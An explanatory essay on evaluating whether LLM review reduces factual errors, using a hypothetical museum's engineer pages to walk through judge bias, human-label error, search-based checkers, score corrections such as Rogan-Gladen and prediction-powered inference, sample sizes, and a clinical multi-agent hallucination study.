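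| Judge | Match with human labels | Claim density | Evidence references | Disclaimers | Contextualization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, original instructions | −0.477 | −0.006 | −0.024 | +0.009 | +0.203 |
| Llama 3.1, new instructions | −0.599 | −0.126 | −0.207 | +0.068 | −0.028 |
| Gemma 4 | −0.772 | −0.181 | −0.427 | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| Qwen 3 | −0.627 | −0.099 | −0.282 | −0.037 | +0.002 |

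The original evaluator agreed with people least. Better instructions alone made Llama agree with them more, and Gemma agreed more still. Much of the difference came from responses that didn't mention the invented item. The original evaluator rated these almost as highly as denials, while Gemma gave them an average of only 0.179.

The fall in claim density ranged from 0.006 to 0.181 on identical texts, a thirtyfold difference. Under the original formula, the four changes combine to lower the score by 0.020 for the original evaluator and by 0.031, 0.051 and 0.029 in the other three rows. The score improved in all four rows, but for different reasons. With the new instructions, nearly all of the improvement comes from claim density and evidence references, which hardly changed under the original evaluator.

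That does not show that the reviewers removed false content, because claim density, evidence references and disclaimers had no reliable relationship to the human labels. Gemma even rated claim density slightly lower in texts that treated the invention as real, possibly because "no such protocol exists" is itself a statement of fact. Under the new instructions, only unqualified statements count, so a reviewer can also lower claim density by adding "may". The labels cover only whether the invented item is real, so claim density could still be informative about other errors.

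The averages also combine two kinds of prompt that gave different results. On prompts about invented things, contextualization scores rose by 0.378 with the original evaluator, 0.274 with Gemma and 0.200 with Qwen. This is reasonable evidence that review made the warnings clearer. Self-preference can't explain the whole rise, because Gemma and Qwen come from other model families and their scores rose too. On the realistic prompts, which are much more like the museum's page, the original evaluator's scores rose by 0.128, while Gemma's and Qwen's fell by 0.111 and 0.082. No person labeled those responses, so nobody knows which judge was right.

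Gosmar and Dahl conclude that their results support better framing but not a reduction in unsupported content.

### Truth known by construction

Gosmar and Dahl invented the false claims, so the annotators didn't have to look anything up. Using invented claims makes labeling fast and removes any doubt about the main fact.

*Good Parenting is all you need* (Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi, 2024), which Gosmar and Dahl cited in their first paper, describes an experiment about one invented person, a Danish artist called Flipfloppidy. A writer model produced a blog post about the artist, a reviewer model checked it for inaccuracies, and the writer then revised it. Seven models filled both roles in every combination, with 100 runs for each, for a total of 4,900 runs. Llama 3 70B identified the artist as invented in 98% of cases and corrected its text in 86%. Mixtral, a weaker model, did so in 55%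 and 46%.

This certainty covers only whether the artist exists. In one run, GPT-4o responded to the review by writing about Asger Jorn, a real Danish artist, and Kwartler and colleagues accepted this as an accurate correction. The new post may well be accurate, but the experiment's design doesn't guarantee its claims about Jorn, so someone would have to check them. The standard for a correction was also unclear. Two other writers admitted their mistake and then kept describing Flipfloppidy in a fictional narrative. Kwartler and colleagues present one of these revisions as a success and the other as a failure.

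A test that uses only invented artists measures sensitivity but not specificity. A reviewer that called every artist unverifiable would flag Flipfloppidy every time. It might also flag Ada Renn, because she left little trace outside the archive. The test would have needed some real but obscure people to detect this problem.

An invented artist is also unusually easy to spot, because the name is unfamiliar and nearly everything in the text is false. An ordinary error on the museum's page would be the wrong year in an otherwise correct paragraph about a real engineer, and a reviewer could have learned that same wrong year from a published source. Neither study tested whether a model that spots inventions also spots ordinary errors. The models in Tsui's study missed most of their natural errors, so success at finding artificial errors may not carry over well to natural ones.

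Planting errors in real text is a better approximation. The museum could change Renn's year of birth to 1841 in a copy of the page and see whether the reviewer flags it. The museum would know the right answer, and the error would be surrounded by true claims. But whoever plants the errors decides how hard they are to find, and the errors a model makes on its own may be harder to find.

### Errors that people miss

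People miss planted errors too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. The specialists had proposed the research questions themselves, in fields where they had published, and knew the work contained hidden tests. Of the 143 test claims, 120 contained planted errors and 23 were true.

The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The published counts imply that the specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors.

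*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied errors in 541 chatbot answers to medical questions. Most of the errors were natural, although some prompts deliberately asked for a false statement. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first marked whether each section of an answer contained an error. Of the 1,741 sections used for the analysis, they all agreed on an error in only 6 and disagreed about 402. GPT-5 checked the same sections and flagged another 389. The researchers then recruited medical experts through the online platform Prolific, along with fact-checkers who had passed the platform's skills test. These recruits reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, and decided which verdict was right.

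The table shows how the first-pass annotators and GPT-5 performed, depending on which labels count as correct:

| Labels treated as correct | Errors an annotator found | Errors GPT-5 found | GPT-5's flags that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical experts' decisions | 21% | 71% | 90% |
| Fact-checkers' decisions | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Unanimous first-pass labels | 100%, by definition | 83% | 2% |

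Almost all of GPT-5's flags count as false alarms under the unanimous first-pass labels, but nine out of ten are right after adjudication. A museum that tested its reviewer against one volunteer's quick reading could therefore reject a good reviewer because the volunteer had missed the errors.

Judged by the medical experts' decisions, medical professionals found 12% of the errors in the first pass, students 22% and AI researchers 37%. This comparison is rough because the groups read different sections. But students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew.

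The first-pass annotators may not have been quite as bad as these figures suggest. Cecil and Freedman told them they didn't need to check citations, but the adjudicators could count a false citation as an error. The adjudicators also read comments from earlier reviewers. If a medical expert initially saw no error or wanted to do more research, they were then asked for a verdict assuming the comments were correct. About 20% of the experts' verdicts became "error" only at that step, and some of the comments may have been wrong.

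The study's adjudicators also saw few sections that neither people nor GPT-5 had flagged, so most errors that both missed went uncounted. GPT-5's flags helped determine which sections went to adjudication, which favors GPT-5. In new runs, whose flags had no influence on the labels, GPT-5 typically found 67% of the errors identified by medical experts and Gemini 3.5 Flash found 59%. Both still found far more than a single annotator, who found 21%.

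Human labels therefore have their own sensitivity and specificity, and the fourth premise applies to people too. Suppose 30 of the 100 claims in the museum's draft are false, and a volunteer notices only the 6 most obvious ones. If the reviewer corrects only those 6, the error rate based on the volunteer's labels falls from 6% to zero, while the true error rate falls from 30% to 24%. If the reviewer had disguised those 6 errors instead of correcting them, the rate based on the volunteer's labels would still fall to zero, but the text would be no more accurate.

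Asking people to rate the whole page would hide even more errors. Cecil and Freedman's annotators also rated each answer as a whole, and these ratings correlated at only −0.39 with the share of sections containing errors. Most of the longer answers with the highest accuracy rating had an error in at least one section.

### What agreement between people shows

Researchers usually report agreement as evidence that labels are reliable, but agreement also depends on how common errors are in the text. Two medical experts judged 114 of Cecil and Freedman's sections. Both found an error in 90 and neither did in 2, so they agreed on 81% of the sections. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05 because errors were so common that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

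Low agreement can also come from differences in how strictly people apply the standard, even when they agree on the facts. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written news reached an alpha of 0.39, and their written reasons showed that most disagreements were of this kind. For example, if Renn designed the Carrow viaduct with a partner, one person might accept "Renn designed the viaduct" and another might reject it, though both know about the partner. Senior experts made the final decisions and gave guidance on the ambiguous claims.

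High agreement can be just as misleading, because annotators can make the same mistake. Two volunteers who both check Renn's year of death against the obituary, for example, will agree on 1898, as the language models did. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes mistakes that annotators share on an ambiguous claim from temporary lapses and from lasting differences between annotators, such as expertise.

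### When people and a search-based checker disagree

A model that searches for evidence can find sources that a person missed, so it is not necessarily wrong when the two disagree. SAFE, a checker from 2024, splits a text into individual facts, runs a series of Google searches on each and judges whether the result snippets support it.

Human labels are sometimes wrong, and some claims are ambiguous. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues ran their own search-based checker on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, and it matched the labels 84.6% of the time. After they compared the disagreements with SciFact's evidence, the checker's estimated accuracy rose to 94.7%, so about two thirds of the disagreements weren't clear mistakes by the checker. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found wrong and ambiguous labels in fact-checking benchmarks. Language models picked out the suspicious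 cases, and people then spent about four minutes checking each one.

In other cases the checker is wrong. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators checked 300 claims without seeing the labels that VeriScore, a search-based checker, had given them. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. At those rates, if a checker marked 20 of 100 claims as unsupported, about 13 of those 20 and about 2 of the other 80 would actually be unsupported, for a total of about 15.

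The audit may overstate the checker's accuracy, because the annotators judged the evidence from a search and would probably have missed whatever the search missed. This matters most for difficult subjects. On the research reports in *DeepFact*, SAFE was right only 55.9% of the time, and checkers of this type often marked a claim as unsupported because the search had failed. A search-based hallucination score for the museum's page could therefore fall when a reviewer replaces true but obscure facts about Renn with facts that are easier to find online.

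### Adjudicating from evidence

Since neither side is reliably right, the adjudicator needs to look at the evidence behind each verdict. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and recorded a link to their source and the passage they relied on. "Supported" or "refuted" took precedence over "not enough information" because those verdicts came with evidence. This rule, with a majority vote where needed, resolved 98% of the labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

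This works better than a simple majority when evidence is hard to find. If two volunteers can't find any record of Renn's death and a third photographs the entry in the burial register, the third volunteer's verdict stands. If one volunteer cites the obituary and another cites the register, the museum should decide which source is more trustworthy before it sees which version of the page would benefit.

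Two more annotators relabeled 50 of the claims using the recorded passages, and all three labels agreed on 94% of them. People evidently interpret the same passage in much the same way. But the test doesn't show that the original annotators had found the best passage, since anyone given only the obituary would confirm 1898.

Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers could conclude that a claim was fabricated if they searched for support and found none. This is reasonable for a journal article that appears in no index, but "cannot be checked" is a safer label for a fact about Renn that only the archive could confirm.

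Models can help people find evidence, as long as people examine what the models find. In *DeepFact*, the specialists compared their own verdicts with those of an AI checker and changed a label only if the checker offered stronger evidence. Over three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, their accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The first round shows how the specialists used the checker:

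| Before the audit | Share of test claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 44.8% | 100% |
| Only the checker right | 28.0% | 80% |
| Only the specialist right | 16.1% | 83% |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | 0% |

The specialists were usually good at deciding whom to believe, but when both sides were wrong about a claim, it never ended up with the right label. Better checkers reduced that problem in later rounds. Most of the test claims contained planted errors, so the gain on natural errors could be smaller.

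Using a model this way can also make the labels favor it. The checker that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues built helped revise the labels in *DeepFact* and then achieved the highest accuracy on them. They acknowledge that repeated updates could adapt the labels to a checker's style of reasoning, and they plan new expert audits to correct for this. The museum should avoid using the model that revised the page to find the evidence for judging it, because that model would probably retrieve the obituary.

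## A study that could confirm a gain in accuracy

The museum can find out whether its review process makes pages more accurate by having people check claims from both the drafts and the final pages. Gosmar and Dahl's annotators labeled only final texts, so their labels couldn't show whether accuracy had improved. An LLM judge can still help, because a few hundred human labels are enough to estimate how far off its scores are. Suppose the museum has a draft and a final version of 60 pages about engineers, and a volunteer who can use the archive.

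### The design

The museum should first write down what would count as a gain, such as a lower true error rate with a loss of coverage of no more than two percentage points. To measure coverage, the volunteer lists the facts each page needs before reading either version, then marks which ones each version gets right. The plan should also state how to count hedged statements and claims that nobody can check. If the museum made these choices after seeing the results, it could easily favor the final pages without meaning to.

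Both versions of a page must answer the same prompt. Some engineers left better records than others, so comparing drafts of some pages with final versions of others would mix the effect of review with differences between the subjects. The draft should also be the best text the museum could get without review. Huang and colleagues showed that self-correction can look effective when the reviewer receives an instruction the writer didn't have.

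One model then extracts claims from both versions, using the same prompt, in a single shuffled batch. Someone should compare a few dozen extracted claims with the original sentences. If the extractor drops phrases such as "according to her obituary", it turns accurate reports into false assertions. This error would affect the final pages more if the reviewers had added such phrases.

Before anyone judges the claims, the museum removes the stage labels and shuffles the claims again. A label showing that a claim comes from a reviewed page may bias a volunteer or a language model toward judging it true. Heavy hedging can still reveal the stage, so it helps to show each claim alone, with only the context needed to understand it.

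The volunteer checks a random sample of claims from each stage, including claims the judge passed. Checking only the flagged claims would reveal the judge's false alarms but none of the errors it missed. The evidence should include sources that the revising models didn't use, such as the burial register.

Finally, the judge should be a model that did not write or revise any of the text. This prevents it from approving its own edits, but it doesn't make the judge independent, since Kohli found that models from different companies share many errors. The study therefore needs the human labels even with a separate judge.

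### Style, disclaimers and planted errors

The museum can learn more by making three altered copies of some drafts and mixing them in with the other texts.

In one copy of each draft, an editor improves the style but keeps every claim and roughly the same length. The true error rate stays the same, so the score should too. If the judge flags 25% of the claims in the drafts but 18% in the restyled copies, better style alone can lower the score by 7 percentage points. Someone has to confirm that the claims are the same, because a model asked to change only the style may correct a date or introduce a wrong one.

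Another copy differs only in added disclaimers, such as "some details of her life are uncertain". A lower hallucination score for this copy would show that the judge rewards caution, as Gosmar and Dahl's formula did. A judge that rates whole pages is more likely to fail this test than one that rates single claims, but the latter could also fail because a single claim can include a hedge such as "perhaps".

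The third copy contains planted errors. If the museum adds 60 false claims to the drafts before review, it can count how many the reviewers correct, delete or leave in. To test the judge, the museum waits until after review and adds a separate set of 60 false claims to copies of both the drafts and the final pages, matching each claim to the style of the surrounding text. If the judge flags 45 of them in the drafts and 27 in the final pages, its sensitivity to these errors has dropped from 75% to 45%, and the fourth premise fails.

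The volunteer should receive some of the planted errors too, because people also miss them. A drop in sensitivity to planted errors is a good reason to distrust the score, but steady sensitivity doesn't prove that the judge detects natural errors equally well at both stages. The museum should exclude the planted errors when it calculates its pages' error rates.

### Two ways to correct a score

Researchers call the human-labeled sample a calibration set because it shows how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth. There are two common ways to use it.

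The Rogan-Gladen correction solves the score equation for the true error rate. If r is the judge's score, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity, then

p = (r + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate, and dividing by Youden's index adjusts for the errors the judge misses. Lee and colleagues show that this correction works even if false claims are more common in the labeled sample than in the rest of the text, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The museum could therefore label extra claims from pages where it expects many errors.

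Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It counts each verdict as 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true, and adds the average difference between people and the judge to the judge's score:

p = judge's average on the unlabeled claims + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labeled claims.

If people find 3 points more errors than the judge in the labeled sample, the museum adds 3 points to the judge's score. The labeled claims must be a random sample of the same text, because the difference depends on how common errors are. With very few labels, a third option is the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, which keeps the judge's estimated error rates within a plausible range.

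### A 15-point fall that becomes 4 points

Suppose the volunteer labels 300 claims from the drafts and 300 from the final pages, and the judge scores another 2,000 from each stage. The judge flags 25% of the draft claims and 10% of the final ones. Its flag rates are the same in the labeled samples, which turn out like this:

| Labeled claims | Drafts | Final pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Volunteer and judge both find an error | 54 | 21 |
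| Only the volunteer finds an error | 30 | 51 |
| Only the judge finds an error | 21 | 9 |
| Neither finds an error | 195 | 219 |

In the drafts, the volunteer finds 9 more errors than the judge, or 3% of the 300 claims. In the final pages the difference is 42, or 14%. The corrected error rates are therefore

drafts: 25% + 3% = 28%

final pages: 10% + 14% = 24%.

The judge reported a fall of 15 points, but the corrected fall is 4. A volunteer who checked only the flagged claims would have confirmed 54 errors in the drafts and 21 in the final pages. The error rate would have seemed to fall from 18% to 7%, because the volunteer would not have seen the 51 errors that the judge missed in the final pages.

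The museum also needs to know how much the 4 points could owe to chance. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of the prediction-powered estimate. For yes-or-no verdicts, it becomes

variance = r(1 − r) ÷ N + (d − m²) ÷ n,

where N is the number of unlabeled claims, n the number of labeled ones, d the share on which people and the judge disagree, and m the average difference between them. The disagreement rate is 17% for the drafts and 20% for the final pages:

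drafts: 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 2,000 + (0.17 − 0.03²) ÷ 300 = 0.00066

final pages: 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 2,000 + (0.20 − 0.14²) ÷ 300 = 0.00065.

If the two samples are independent, the variance of the fall is the sum of the two variances, 0.0013. The standard error is the square root of that, 3.6 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 7 points. The true fall could be anywhere from −3 to +11 points, so the study neither shows a gain nor rules one out, but it does rule out the 15-point improvement that the judge reported.

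### Why each stage needs its own labels

It would be cheaper to label only the drafts and apply the same correction to both stages. In this example, that would be a serious mistake. The judge's sensitivity is 54 out of 84, or 64%, on the drafts, but 21 out of 72, or 29%, on the final pages. Its specificity rises from 90% to 96%. With each stage's own rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction also gives 28% and 24%. But if the museum uses the drafts' rates for the final pages, it gets

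(0.10 + 0.903 − 1) ÷ (0.643 + 0.903 − 1) = 0.5%.

The museum would then announce that review had cut the error rate from 28% to almost zero, and it could truthfully say that it had corrected the score using human labels. Prediction-powered inference would give a smaller error, but adding the 3-point correction from the drafts to the final score would still give 13% instead of 24%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real case in which Mistral Large judged answers to exam questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, whose true accuracy was known from the answer key. The table gives each estimate of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with its 95% interval. The prediction-powered method is PPI++, a weighted version that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor.

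| Estimate | Biology | Math |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma was better at biology, but the raw scores put Qwen well ahead, and correcting them with shared labels more than doubled the error. The correction divides by Youden's index, so a small index greatly magnifies any mismatch between the two models. Using separate labels for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the Rogan-Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

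The math results show why it is risky to share labels just because a test finds no clear difference in the judge's error rates. The interval for the difference in Youden's index included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen where there was practically none. When the real gap is close to zero, even a small mismatch in error rates can produce a false lead.

The same problem can arise with a draft and its revision. Review tends to remove the errors that are easiest to detect, so the museum has particular reason to expect the judge's sensitivity to differ between the two.

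### How many claims to label

The number of labels depends mainly on the size of the gain the museum hopes to detect. These are the numbers of human-labeled claims needed per stage for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, using human labels alone and treating the claims as independent:

| True error rate, drafts to final pages | Labels per stage |
|---|---:|
| 30% to 15% | 120 |
| 30% to 20% | 290 |
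| 28% to 24% | 1,900 |

At four minutes a claim, the volunteer would need about 16 hours to confirm a 15-point gain and more than 250 hours to confirm a 4-point gain. The museum might reasonably decide that a 4-point gain isn't worth the trouble.

But claims on the same page aren't independent. If a model has confused Renn with another engineer, it will probably get her birthplace, her training and her bridges wrong together. Kohli's formula for the effective number of judges also works for labeled claims on a page. Suppose the correlation between errors on the same page is 0.1. If the 300 labels come from 15 pages, 20 from each, the labels on each page count as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 6.9 independent claims, or about 103 across all the pages. The interval in the example then widens from about 7 points either side to about 12. If the labels come from all 60 pages, 5 from each, they count as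 about 214 independent claims, and the interval is about 8 points either side. The volunteer should therefore check a few claims on many pages, even though it's slower to look up a new engineer each time.

A bootstrap can provide an interval that allows for this. A program repeatedly draws a random set of pages, with repeats, and recalculates the fall in the error rate each time. Whenever it draws a page, it must include all the labeled claims from both versions. If some pages have high error rates at both stages, keeping the versions together can narrow the interval by removing part of the variation between pages.

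The Rogan-Gladen correction is also harder to use when the error rate is low. If only 5% of the claims are false, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 false ones. A judge that flags 9 of those has a measured sensitivity of 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 80%. As the museum's pages become more accurate, it needs more labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity with the same precision.

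### How many labels a judge can save

In the worked example, the judge scored 4,000 claims that nobody else checked. This is what they added, using the same 600 human labels each time:

| Method | 95% interval for the 4-point fall |
|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | ± 7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 7.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | ± 6.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | ± 15.9 points |

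The unweighted method gives the museum a very slightly worse estimate than the human labels alone, because the judge's disagreements with the volunteer add slightly more noise than its extra verdicts remove. The weighted version averages the prediction-powered estimate with the plain human average, using the weight that gives the smallest variance, which here is about half.

Dorner and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any such method can save. They consider unbiased estimates made from a random sample of human labels and a larger set of a judge's yes-or-no verdicts. The best possible method multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

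1 ÷ (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human verdicts and the judge's. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it judges. The multiplier is therefore at most 2, so 300 labels can do the work of 600 at best, however many more claims the judge scores.

For example, if 95% of a text's claims are true and the judge is right about 95% of all the claims, the judge makes as many errors as the text does. So its verdicts can't closely match the real errors, even though 95% sounds like excellent agreement.

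The multiplier stayed below 2 in tests on multiple-choice questions and on people's preferences between chatbot answers, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2, even for some judges stronger than the model they judged.

The museum's judge is slightly more accurate than the theorem assumes. It judges 83% of the draft claims correctly, while 72% of the draft claims are true. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to such cases. If the judge makes e times as many mistakes as the writer, the multiplier is at most 2 ÷ e, which is 3.3 for the drafts. The actual correlation gives a multiplier of only 1.5 for the drafts and 1.1 for the final pages, where the judge misses most of the errors.

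There are ways to save more. The limit doesn't apply in the same way when checking is much easier than writing, as it might be if the judge could look up each claim in a scan of the burial register. Judges that report a probability instead of a yes or no did somewhat better in the tests. Sampling separately from claims the judge finds easy and claims it finds hard might also help, although Dorner and colleagues' experiments suggest that this rarely saves more than a factor of 2 for the strongest models.

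Lee and colleagues ask a similar question about the Rogan-Gladen correction, assuming that the judge can score unlimited claims. If half the claims are false and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected score is more precise than the same human labels alone. If a fifth are false, both must be above about 89%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. None was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

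An LLM judge is still useful for finding claims worth checking, and a better judge would reduce the number of human labels needed. But a museum that wants to know whether its pages have become more accurate should put most of its effort into the sample of claims checked by people.

### What to report

Official guidance on AI evaluation is recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments on draft guidance until March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of measurement bodies, published advice on automated evaluations, which it says often rely on an LLM to grade responses. Another NIST report recommends statistical models that separate the difficulty of test items from other sources of variation,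 which would suit a museum whose pages differ a lot in difficulty.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* has the most specific checklist for judges. According to the checklist, researchers should state whether a result is raw or corrected, and by what method. They should also state how many human labels they used and whether the compared texts shared them. They should report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index, as well as the difference in the index between the texts, with an interval for each. They should explain which sources of chance variation each interval covers. If the judge is poor or inconsistent, they should weaken the claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better result.

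Dorner and colleagues explain why a judge's agreement with people, which isn't on the list, would be a poor substitute. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of claims can overstate or understate the error rate by as much as 10 points. If it erred in opposite directions on the drafts and the final pages, it could misstate the change by 20 points. In the worked example, agreement fell only from 83% for the drafts to 80% for the final pages, while the judge's underestimate of the error rate grew from 3 points to 14.

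The museum could report its result like this: "Our judge flagged 25% of draft claims and 10% of final claims. After correction with 300 human labels per stage, the error rates were 28% and 24%, a fall of 4 points (95% interval −3 to +11)." It would also report the coverage results, the judge's error rates and how it handled claims from the same page.

### A clinical study with outside evidence

A study from October 2026 meets many of these requirements. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested whether several copies of a model make fewer unsupported claims together than one copy does alone. They compared a single model with three arrangements:

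- A panel of three specialists, with a moderator who keeps only what at least two of them support.
- A debate in which three agents revise their answers over two rounds and another agent writes the final answer.
- A hierarchy in which three agents propose answers, three more improve them and another combines the results.

Four models each worked through 200 items from three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about patients' discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries. The researchers scored the explanation given with each answer, because a clinician may act on a false statement in the explanation even when the answer is right.

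The judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, wasn't one of the four models. It split each explanation into claims and compared each claim with a reference. For the exam questions, the reference was the question itself and a human-written explanation of the correct answer. If these didn't settle a claim, the judge searched 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work, which none of the systems had access to. The hallucination rate for these questions was the share of claims that the evidence contradicted or couldn't settle.

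Of the 36 comparisons with a single model, 12 had a 95% interval that excluded zero. The rate fell in four of these, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. On the exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 15.3% alone to 13.1% with the panel, while the small Llama 3.2 3B's rate rose from 29.7% to 35.1% with the debate. If nothing had changed, about two of the 36 intervals would exclude zero by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all 12.

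Collaboration improved task performance in 23 of the 36 comparisons, so better answers didn't reliably come with fewer unsupported claims. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made little difference, while changing the model that wrote the final answer mattered much more. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama as the final writer in the hierarchy, the share of exam-question claims that the evidence contradicted fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the other agents seem to have contributed very little.

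In a small check of the judge, two of the researchers labeled 150 claims from the exam questions, 100 claims about patients' notes and 100 pairs of possibly contradictory claims, without seeing the judge's verdicts or which system had written the text. On the exam claims, the two people agreed 64% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41. The judge's average kappa with them was higher, at 0.55. That makes the judge a reasonable substitute for another annotator, but the two people disagreed too often to be a very reliable standard. They also saw only the supplied reference, so this check doesn't cover the judge's verdicts after searching the textbooks.

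| Requirement | Did the study meet it? |
|---|---|
| Same test items for the compared systems | Yes |
| Same method of extracting claims | Yes |
| Judge that didn't write the text | Yes |
| Evidence the writers couldn't see | Yes, for the exam questions |
| Blind human labels | Yes, by two of the researchers |
| Judge's errors corrected separately for each system | No |
| Coverage measured | No |

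The missing correction matters most for the small changes. If 20% of claims were truly unsupported, an 11-point drop in the judge's sensitivity could produce GPT-5.4-mini's whole 2.2-point improvement with the panel. A similar drop couldn't explain the result of replacing Llama, because the judge would have had to miss about 70% of the contradictions it had caught before. The 150 labels, spread evenly over the 16 combinations of four models and four arrangements, would give about nine each, far too few to estimate the judge's error rates for any one combination.

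The rates also depend on the evidence. A claim that the textbooks don't mention counts as fabricated even if it is true, so Jang and colleagues treat the fabrication rate as an upper bound. In a pilot with 336 claims that the explanation of the answer hadn't settled, their collection settled 68%, while the passages supplied with the exam questions settled 42%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the panel lowered the share of contradicted claims from 5.6% to 4.9% but raised the share that the evidence couldn't settle from 14.7% to 17.4%. Some of the additional unsettled claims may be correct.

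Jang and colleagues also tested revision directly. They showed each model the claims in its answer that the judge had flagged, along with any contradicting passage, and asked it to answer again. GPT-5.4-mini's rate of contradicted claims on the exam questions fell from 4.2% to 2.0%. Llama didn't measurably reduce any type of error.

This comparison is closer to the museum's process than the main one, but the judge that flagged the errors also scored the new answers. The models rewrote only the answers with flagged claims, while the others kept their clean scores. The average hallucination score could therefore fall even if the feedback was useless, because an answer that was unusually bad the first time tends to be better the second. Asking the models to answer the same items again without the feedback would show how much of the fall came from chance, and blind human labels on both sets of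 answers would show how much came from the judge.
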